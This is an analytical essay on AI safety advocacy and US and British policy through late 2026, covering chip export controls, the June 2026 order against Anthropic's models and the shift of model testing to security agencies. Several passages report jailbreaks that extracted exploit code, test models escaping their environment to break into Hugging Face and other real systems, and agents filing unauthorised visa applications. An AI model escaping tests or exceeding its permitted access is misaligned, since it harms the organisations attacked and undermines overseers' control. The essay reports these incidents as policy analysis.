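Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the first controls, which the Biden administration issued on 7 October 2022, and gave a military reason for them. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes them as intended to counter China's acquisition of semiconductor and supercomputer technology that could modernise its armed forces. Safety advocates were pleased with the controls, but their approval does not show that they were responsible for them.

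A year later the Bureau closed some of the gaps. It had been judging chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another, which let companies sell powerful chips with slower connections. It now considered computing power per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries through which chips might reach China, and covered more chipmaking machines. The hawks had prevailed both times, although Nvidia soon designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could keep selling under the new limits.

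The October 2023 rule left a larger gap. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that a Chinese company could not buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in a data centre abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the leading importers of advanced AI chips.

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to most of the world. The rule came closer than any other measure in this period to the worldwide tracking of computing power that some safety advocates want. Nvidia and other chip companies opposed it because it threatened their sales to friendly countries as well as hostile ones. The Trump administration, which wanted friendly countries to buy American chips, announced that spring that it would not enforce the rule, and the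 government put nothing comparable in its place for the next eighteen months.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia then sought access to the Chinese market itself. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chipmakers, and he spent months lobbying to sell a more powerful chip there. In December, after meeting President Xi Jinping of China, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but a generation behind the Blackwell.

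The Bureau wrote this into its rules in January 2026, when it began reviewing each licence application case by case instead of presuming it would refuse. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States. Buyers had to pass checks, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 per cent tariff. Carson and Cass had asked for a similar protection for American customers four months earlier, but they wanted it in a law, while the administration used it to make a sale to China more acceptable.

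Nvidia gained less from the export licenses than it expected. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Bureau had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then. Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and withheld permission for large imports, so about 600,000 H200s piled up in Hong Kong. Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending in October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why.

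Trump never granted Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation had written a memo opposing the sales, but many people with far better access to the president had also opposed them, and there is no evidence that the memo changed his mind.

### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act was the coalition's first big attempt to bind the White House by law. Its supporters attached it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which the Senate passed in October 2025. The press report *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes how the company tried to make the argument about "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. Banks, who had written the Act, was hard to portray that way. He defended it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First" measure to keep American chips from being used against Americans.

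Some criticism came from outside the industry. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the bill to Biden's diffusion rule and objected that it would restrict even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In December negotiators dropped the provision from the final defence bill. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it, with the White House's support. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

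In January 2026, soon after the H200 decision, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licences for some chips, ban sales of stronger ones to China and let Congress block a licence. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, compared this to Congress's oversight of arms sales. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that he had shared a post complaining that the bill would constrain the president and that "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff had organised it. The White House wanted to keep its power to decide which chips China could buy and use it in dealings with Beijing.

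The Chip Security Act is closer to the safety movement's own ideas. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican and leading China hawk, introduced it in May 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most popular method of verifying a chip's location, with help from Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which responds with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay shows the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. If a chip that should be in Malaysia takes too long to respond to a server there, it has probably been moved.

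The bill as introduced gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require such checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the technology untested and potentially infeasible, and the bill's sponsors made concessions. When the House committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, the bill no longer required companies to install location tracking, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Companies could count some existing business practices as security measures, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of the rules. In their press release, the sponsors still promoted it as a location-verification bill.

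Two months later the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their reports lead to. It would help the Bureau find smugglers without requiring Nvidia to change its chips.

### The scandal and the position in late 2026

In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies evade the export controls. Singapore police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

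Between the resignation and the return, the Bureau issued a rule against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give such companies more computing power than about 750 H200s provide. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence for advanced chips whatever they plan to do with them. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

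The Bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split inside the government. The firm also doubts that the Bureau has all the authority it claims. The Bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it needed one, but Congress had not passed it. A court could therefore undo part of what the hawks won in November.

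By early December the three main bills were close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the new defence bill. AI OVERWATCH would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, although Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that made the ban permanent. The Chip Security Act would require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring". It matters a great deal which of these the Commerce Department accepts, because an owner's record of where its chips are supposed to be is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

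Nvidia had already begun to retreat, announcing days before Huang testified to the Senate that it would require some foreign customers to run software that can locate its chips. That makes the industry's earlier claim that tracking might be infeasible hard to believe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 per cent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), and said he expected concessions in return. Congress still had to pass the defence bill and Trump had to sign it.

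Goldstone's argument that crises explain success better than tactics do fits this history well. A coalition with largely the same members and arguments lost in 2025 but was winning a year later, after a spy scandal made Nvidia hard to defend. The years of preparation still mattered, because the bills were ready when legislators wanted something to pass.

### Do the controls buy time?

Critics of the alliance say that chip controls intensify the race with China and make an agreement on AI harder to reach. Supporters reply that the controls provide more time and give American negotiators something to trade.

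The critics can point to Beijing's response. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule, and to build up its own chip industry, the government had already turned away H200s that Chinese companies badly wanted. This suggests that easing the controls would no longer do much to slow China's drive for independence. It doesn't show that the controls caused that drive, since Beijing had good reasons to want its own chips before 2022. The controls also haven't prevented the American and Chinese governments from talking. In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed reports that the two would begin discussions on AI safety (on the news page that carries its *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*), though talks are a long way from an agreement.

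The claim about bargaining power is partly right. Washington has traded controls away more than once. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that covered subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and the Treasury secretary announced this as part of trade negotiations with China, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). Trump's decision on the H200 also followed a meeting with Xi. But the president decides what to ask for in return, and in these two cases he was pursuing trade and revenue. Advocates who defend the controls as a bargaining chip for an AI treaty are relying on the president to use them for that purpose.

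Individual measures also differ more than either side usually admits. The GAIN AI Act would have sent more chips to American laboratories, so it could have accelerated frontier AI development even as it slowed China. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not increase anyone's supply of chips, and they might help enforce a treaty limiting the training of very large models, because any such treaty would need a way to find the chips. An advocate who fears a race therefore has good reason to support the Chip Security Act and be wary of the GAIN AI Act, but Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed both.

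The controls have gained time only to the extent that they have held back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Lau is well informed because he runs one of the companies that the rule affects, but that also gives him a reason to complain. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even if only half of that came from Chinese demand, renting had become a bigger source of chips for China than legal purchases, which were about $10 billion a year.

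The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting they were trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips. If so, the controls did not keep the best chips from the developers they were meant to slow.

This evidence suggests that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese companies but did not cut them off. Nobody can say with confidence how many months this set them back, because nobody knows what Chinese laboratories would have built with an unrestricted supply. For three years, the Bureau also left Chinese companies able to rent computing power, so the tightest version of the controls has hardly begun to have an effect.

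### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the government used the same kind of law against an American developer. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

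In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

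The government said it feared a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive then called the Treasury secretary. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) first connected the order with a different warning, from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose testers had made progress towards a jailbreak that would work on many kinds of request. Sacks said that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

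According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the danger was slight. The company ran the same tests on older and weaker models, and every one it tested could produce the same attack code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, the order denied British hospitals an ability that anyone could already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence.

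On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June, after 18 days, he lifted the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary standard for the industry. It presented these promises as its own proposals, but in his letter of 26 June Lutnick had praised "significant progress" in the negotiations and mentioned the company's commitment to work on testing standards, so the promises were probably among the conditions for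 lifting the order.

Some observers thought the order was a punishment. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic that spring in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the company was suing. Anthropic had also just filed to go public, and the government's ability to shut off its main product would worry investors. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him and Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

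There is decent evidence that officials were not acting only to hurt Anthropic. The warning came from Amazon, which had money at stake in Anthropic's success. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which officials would have had no reason to do if they only wanted to hurt Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic received an order after reportedly turning down a request.

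The order was probably both a safety measure and a means of pressure. Officials seem to have been genuinely alarmed by the jailbreak, and Anthropic did strengthen its safeguards. But a ban on foreigners is a strange remedy for a jailbreak that American criminals can use just as well. It makes more sense as the quickest legal tool officials had to make a reluctant company negotiate. An executive order ten days earlier had set up voluntary testing of new models and, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), expressly created no power to require a licence. Export law let the Commerce Department get much the same result.

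Congress, not the safety movement, created that power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the government had already tried to restrict exports of encryption software in the 1990s. Anthropic had asked for a different power, to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Instead, the government sent it a letter on a Friday evening without giving reasons. Ball suggested that people who fear extinction might still welcome the order because it could slow AI down. The order slowed one American developer for 18 days, but the government issued it because of a danger from hackers, and it set no limit on how capable the next model could be.

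### The five questions

Judging by their letters, the safety advocates, the smaller partners in the coalition, wanted fewer advanced chips in China, more available to American buyers, and a way to catch smugglers. Their private hopes for slower, safer development of frontier AI may have mattered more to them, but they did not ask Congress for that. The hawks in Congress wanted to weaken China's armed forces and AI companies, and to take some control over exports from the president. The White House was only occasionally one of the larger partners. It wanted to sell chips, collect a tariff and keep its freedom to bargain with Beijing, and it sided with Nvidia for most of 2025 and early 2026.

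If the defence bill passes, the hawks will get most of what they wanted, and the safety groups will get the laws they endorsed, though with a weaker form of chip tracking than the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had backed. Gamson would have counted these laws as "new advantages", but it is hard to say how far the safety groups were responsible for them. Cotton, Banks and Mast had their own reasons for their bills, and lobbying had failed to advance the legislation until the scandal. None of the chip measures requires an American laboratory to test a model or slow down. The June order did slow one laboratory, but the coalition had no part in it.

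The safety groups made few concessions that they could not reverse. Americans for Responsible Innovation could still welcome talks with China, and nobody made it drop another campaign. The main drawback is that the group is on record telling Congress that American laboratories need more chips to build the best AI. This will make it harder to argue that the same laboratories should slow down, and a company that opposes a rule requiring this can quote the group's letters against it.

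The safety groups could easily leave the coalition, since they signed endorsements, not contracts, but leaving would achieve very little. They have no large bloc of voters and no veto over the bills, and the national-security hawks would continue without them. Their best chance to ask for more was while the bills could still be amended, when a legislator who valued their technical help on chip tracking might have added a requirement for American developers in return.

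## Government testing of AI models moves to security agencies

Advocates who want mandatory tests of AI models have had to pursue policies other than chip controls. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each set up a body to examine frontier models, and safety researchers helped build both. But in the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, now decides which models deserve special attention.

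### The Biden order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its strongest provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defence and demand information from it. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a very large model, how they protected its weights, and what their own testers found when they tried to make it misbehave. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any developer had yet used. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

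The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Safety advocates had thus got loss of control into a presidential order, alongside two dangers that security officials already took seriously.

Congress had passed no general law on AI and showed no sign of passing one. The security basis allowed the White House to act anyway, because the Defense Production Act let it compel reports without a vote in Congress. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had done so.

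The RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the American armed forces since the 1940s, helped with the drafting. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House and had a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute and its fellows. The funding shows that safety-minded donors had access to the people writing policy, but not who wrote which clause. Officials who dealt with weapons and cyberattacks also had their own reasons to want the reports.

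The order bound companies, but the next president could revoke it. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The duty to report had lasted less than fifteen months. Four months before the repeal, the Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule. Yandle expected rules won through a hard struggle to last, but supporters of this one had won it with little effort. The companies gained nothing from it, and no organised group of voters would miss it.

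### Two institutes

Britain moved first, in the spring of 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI. The government chose Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth, an investor, had just called in the Financial Times for a slower race to "God-like AI". The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Sunak hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The same week, the Biden administration announced an American institute of the same name and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards but does not regulate. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024.

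Both bodies depended on agreements with the companies. Late in 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results, which was close to what many advocates had hoped for. But security agencies already had a role. In an October 2024 memorandum, Biden left voluntary, unclassified testing to the American institute and directed the NSA to develop classified tests of what models could do in cyberattacks.

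The British institute soon had the stronger record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Ten other countries set up similar bodies, and several of them use Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. The institute also drew skilled engineers into government for less than companies pay.

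### New names in 2025

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, at a security conference in Munich. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to study cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in AI systems from abroad. In September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

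Research on loss of control grew in Britain, though a sceptic who had read Wæver on securitization would have predicted that it would shrink in both places. In April 2025 the AI Security Institute released tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to other computers. Its research agenda the next month included both alignment and methods for controlling a model that may be working against its operators. In July it opened a £15 million fund for alignment research, to which Anthropic and the Canadian government contributed. The institute had about thirty technical researchers in the spring of 2024 and more than a hundred the following year. It also continued its work on misuse. One study featured on its website found that two leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones released four to seven months earlier.

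The American centre's 2025 remit, by contrast, did not mention loss of control, and by late 2026 the centre had little capacity for any research. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement left after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

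Some public testing continues elsewhere in NIST, the centre's parent. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service, announced in July, that grades models in selected areas using its own data. But grading performance is very different from the work Christiano was hired to lead.

Both governments dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other, so the change of name can't explain why the two bodies fared so differently. Money and political protection probably mattered more. The British institute also stayed inside the science ministry, where its researchers could keep publishing. Britain has no large AI company of its own (Google DeepMind is American-owned), so its ministers risk less when a public body casts doubt on a frontier model.

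### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

Anthropic prompted the US government to return to testing AI models in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners before any wider release. The model was very good at finding flaws in important software that people had overlooked for years. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* explains that the partners were meant to strengthen their defences first. An attacker with the same model could have used those flaws to break in. The administration had shown little interest in AI safety, but it recognised this as a security problem.

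Some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines. The draft order that leaked on 22 May contained nothing that strong. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks still lobbied against it overnight, and the White House cancelled a signing ceremony to which it had already invited AI executives. Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

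The president signed the order on 2 June after all. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final text nearly identical to the leaked draft, but the order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from up to 90 in the draft.

Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA and officials from the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks and set a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold and therefore counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask for that decision, may give the government access up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and may work with officials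 to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that handed over its model one day before the partner release would still be within the framework.

None of this is compulsory. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licence, permit or clearance before release. Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite concern. He called the order a win for the "military-industrial complex" and said it was not really voluntary. The Commerce Department gave his view some support ten days later, when it used export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

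The law firm DLA Piper remarks in *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) that NIST and the civilian cybersecurity agency might once have featured much more prominently in such an order. NIST, the home of the American testing centre, now only gives advice through the commerce secretary. The definition of a covered model is also narrower, including only models that are good at cyberattacks, with no equivalent of the 2023 language about models that evade human control. The order would therefore not cover a model that was skilled at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at hacking.

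### The summer incidents and the Accord

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an accident of the kind the advocates had been warning about. It had been testing the cyber abilities of several models together, with some of their restrictions switched off. The models escaped the test environment and exploited software flaws to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had searched its past evaluations and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered a real organisation's systems without permission.

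Security officials could treat these incidents as computer break-ins, while safety advocates saw loss of control. The June order was better suited to dealing with them as break-ins. A test of cyber ability can show that a model is able to break into a company, but finding out whether it will do so unasked takes a different test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom the Associated Press interviewed, says there is still no standard procedure for testing how safely AI agents act. He gives the example of an agent booking a flight, where a tester who checks only that the booking is correct will miss a serious mistake made along the way.

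The order's section on crime has a similar gap. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI had meant to attack Hugging Face.

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework within days of these disclosures. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. More than a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still published none of it.

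On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. American law has required similar safeguards for listed companies' accounts since the Enron scandal, but the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology. The day before the signing, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) had reported that former government evaluators and other experts thought the two companies were trying to set the terms of their own supervision, which the Accord largely let them do.

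### The task force under Jay Clayton

Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of Defense; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, but he made none of them members.

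The members first met on 15 October and set up three committees. CNA, the Singapore broadcaster, reports that Michael leads the committee on incident reporting and response, Kupor leads critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads law enforcement. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on carrying out the Accord. Sacks, who had dismissed the May draft as something for doomers, leads a study of the risks. The force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are due in the first half of February 2027.

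Michael's committee may matter most to safety advocates. The White House asked him to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". Clayton said mandatory reporting was under consideration after Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. He also insisted that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. That principle would cover at least some cases of loss of control, since a company could not excuse itself by saying the system had acted alone. It might also cover a model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory and harms no outsider, depending on how the committee defines an incident.

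In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise its investigations and work with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* summarises the founding memorandum, which concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and again leaves out loss of control. The memorandum also directs the task force's lawyers to support legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

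Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American testing centre had been instructed to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the tiny centre might get more money and attention if it worked closer to the president. Both predictions are plausible, but outsiders will have trouble checking either while the centre publishes nothing.

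### What the letters asked for

Advocates made most of their requests in open letters. In May a coalition of conservative groups led by Humans First asked Trump to require safety tests before the release of any frontier model. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steve Bannon among the signatories, along with dozens of pastors and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The letter compared AI to nuclear material and aircraft, which companies can't use without government approval.

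Brad Carson and Brendan Steinhauser led the second letter, on 30 July. MeriTalk reported that they called the Hugging Face breach the clearest possible "warning shot" and asked for an independent investigation. They also wanted the White House to build on the June order with a rules-based process for assessing risk.

Two more letters followed in September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes one in which more than two dozen organisations asked for the secret framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the other, a letter to the Senate, on 16 September. It was the most demanding of all, and its twenty signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", and wrote openly about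 loss of control, which the same groups had kept out of their letters on chips.

| Request | Letter | What had come of it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory tests before release | May | The June order kept testing voluntary and refused licensing |
| Independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach | July | OpenAI let outside researchers examine it; the White House announced no inquiry |
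| Rules-based process for assessing risk | July | The White House finished a framework but kept the rules secret |
| Publication of the framework | Early September | The White House had not released it when CBS News checked that month |
| Binding standards set by government | 16 September | The companies made voluntary promises in the Accord |
| Mandatory, independent audits | 16 September | The Accord provides for an external auditor, without legal force |
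| Freedom for states to pass stronger laws | 16 September | Congress had not settled the question |

The advocates came closest to getting what they wanted on audits. They had been asking for outside scrutiny for years, and an external auditor is a real concession. But the Associated Press points out that a company that hires its own evaluators can restrict what they see and end the arrangement. To avoid this problem, the September letter had asked for audits that companies could not refuse.

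It is also hard to credit the letters with even the partial successes. By the time Trump met the executives, the public had heard about several break-ins, and an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. The Associated Press links Trump's change of policy to that resignation. Similarly, the chip bills advanced after a scandal, when lobbying had failed to move them.

These coalitions contained hardly any security people. Carson's group had found former officials to sign alongside it on chips, but for binding rules on American developers it turned to consumer organisations, open-government campaigners and religious conservatives, who are closer to the popular allies McCoy recommends. Security agencies had by then obtained a form of testing that suited them and had no obvious reason to campaign for a stricter one.

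### The case for secrecy and voluntary terms

The government has a respectable argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. Attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability which methods work and which models to steal. Developers could also train their models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, so the scores would mean little. If the threshold were public, a company might keep its model just below it. For these reasons, even independent testers usually keep some questions private.

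Voluntary terms also have practical advantages. Companies hold most of the expertise and all the unreleased models, and they may share more if the information is confidential and can't be used to block a product. Clayton says he wants a "candid and comprehensive" exchange that keeps the government informed without "holding people back". A voluntary framework could start within 60 days, while a licensing law might take Congress years. Officials who believe China is close behind see every month of delay as dangerous.

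This argument justifies keeping the test questions secret much better than it justifies keeping the whole framework secret. The public could know how a company submits a model, which agencies test it, how long they have and what happens if the model fails, without learning how to attack a power grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written to strengthen the June order, objects to accepting AI systems on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national-security matter also gives the executive more discretion and makes privacy, civil rights and consumer protection lower priorities.

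Voluntary testing is hardest to justify when a company has the most to hide, because a developer that expects a bad result can decline the test and loses nothing under the June order. Officials could threaten to use export law, as Anthropic discovered, but then the real rules would be whatever officials might do to a company that refuses, which outsiders can't see.

### Britain's institute after the summer

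The British institute shows what a well-funded body can do without legal powers, and how easily it can lose access to models. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American laboratories to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, but the Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. The institute had, however, published a letter stating that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, conceded that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

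The institute's funding nevertheless grew. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for it in the October budget, in a package the government justified by citing cyber, biological and "emerging AI-enabled" threats. The security label appears to have helped. The institute works on both protection from hackers and the alignment problem, and a finance minister can more easily defend spending on the former.

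In late November the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute published the letter on 30 November as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's main conclusion, which Burnham read to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

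Nearly two years after the institute changed its name, its directors warned a head of government about loss of control over AI, and that leader made their warning public the next day. This is strong evidence that a security institute does not have to abandon the issue. Few campaigning groups could have achieved as much from outside government.

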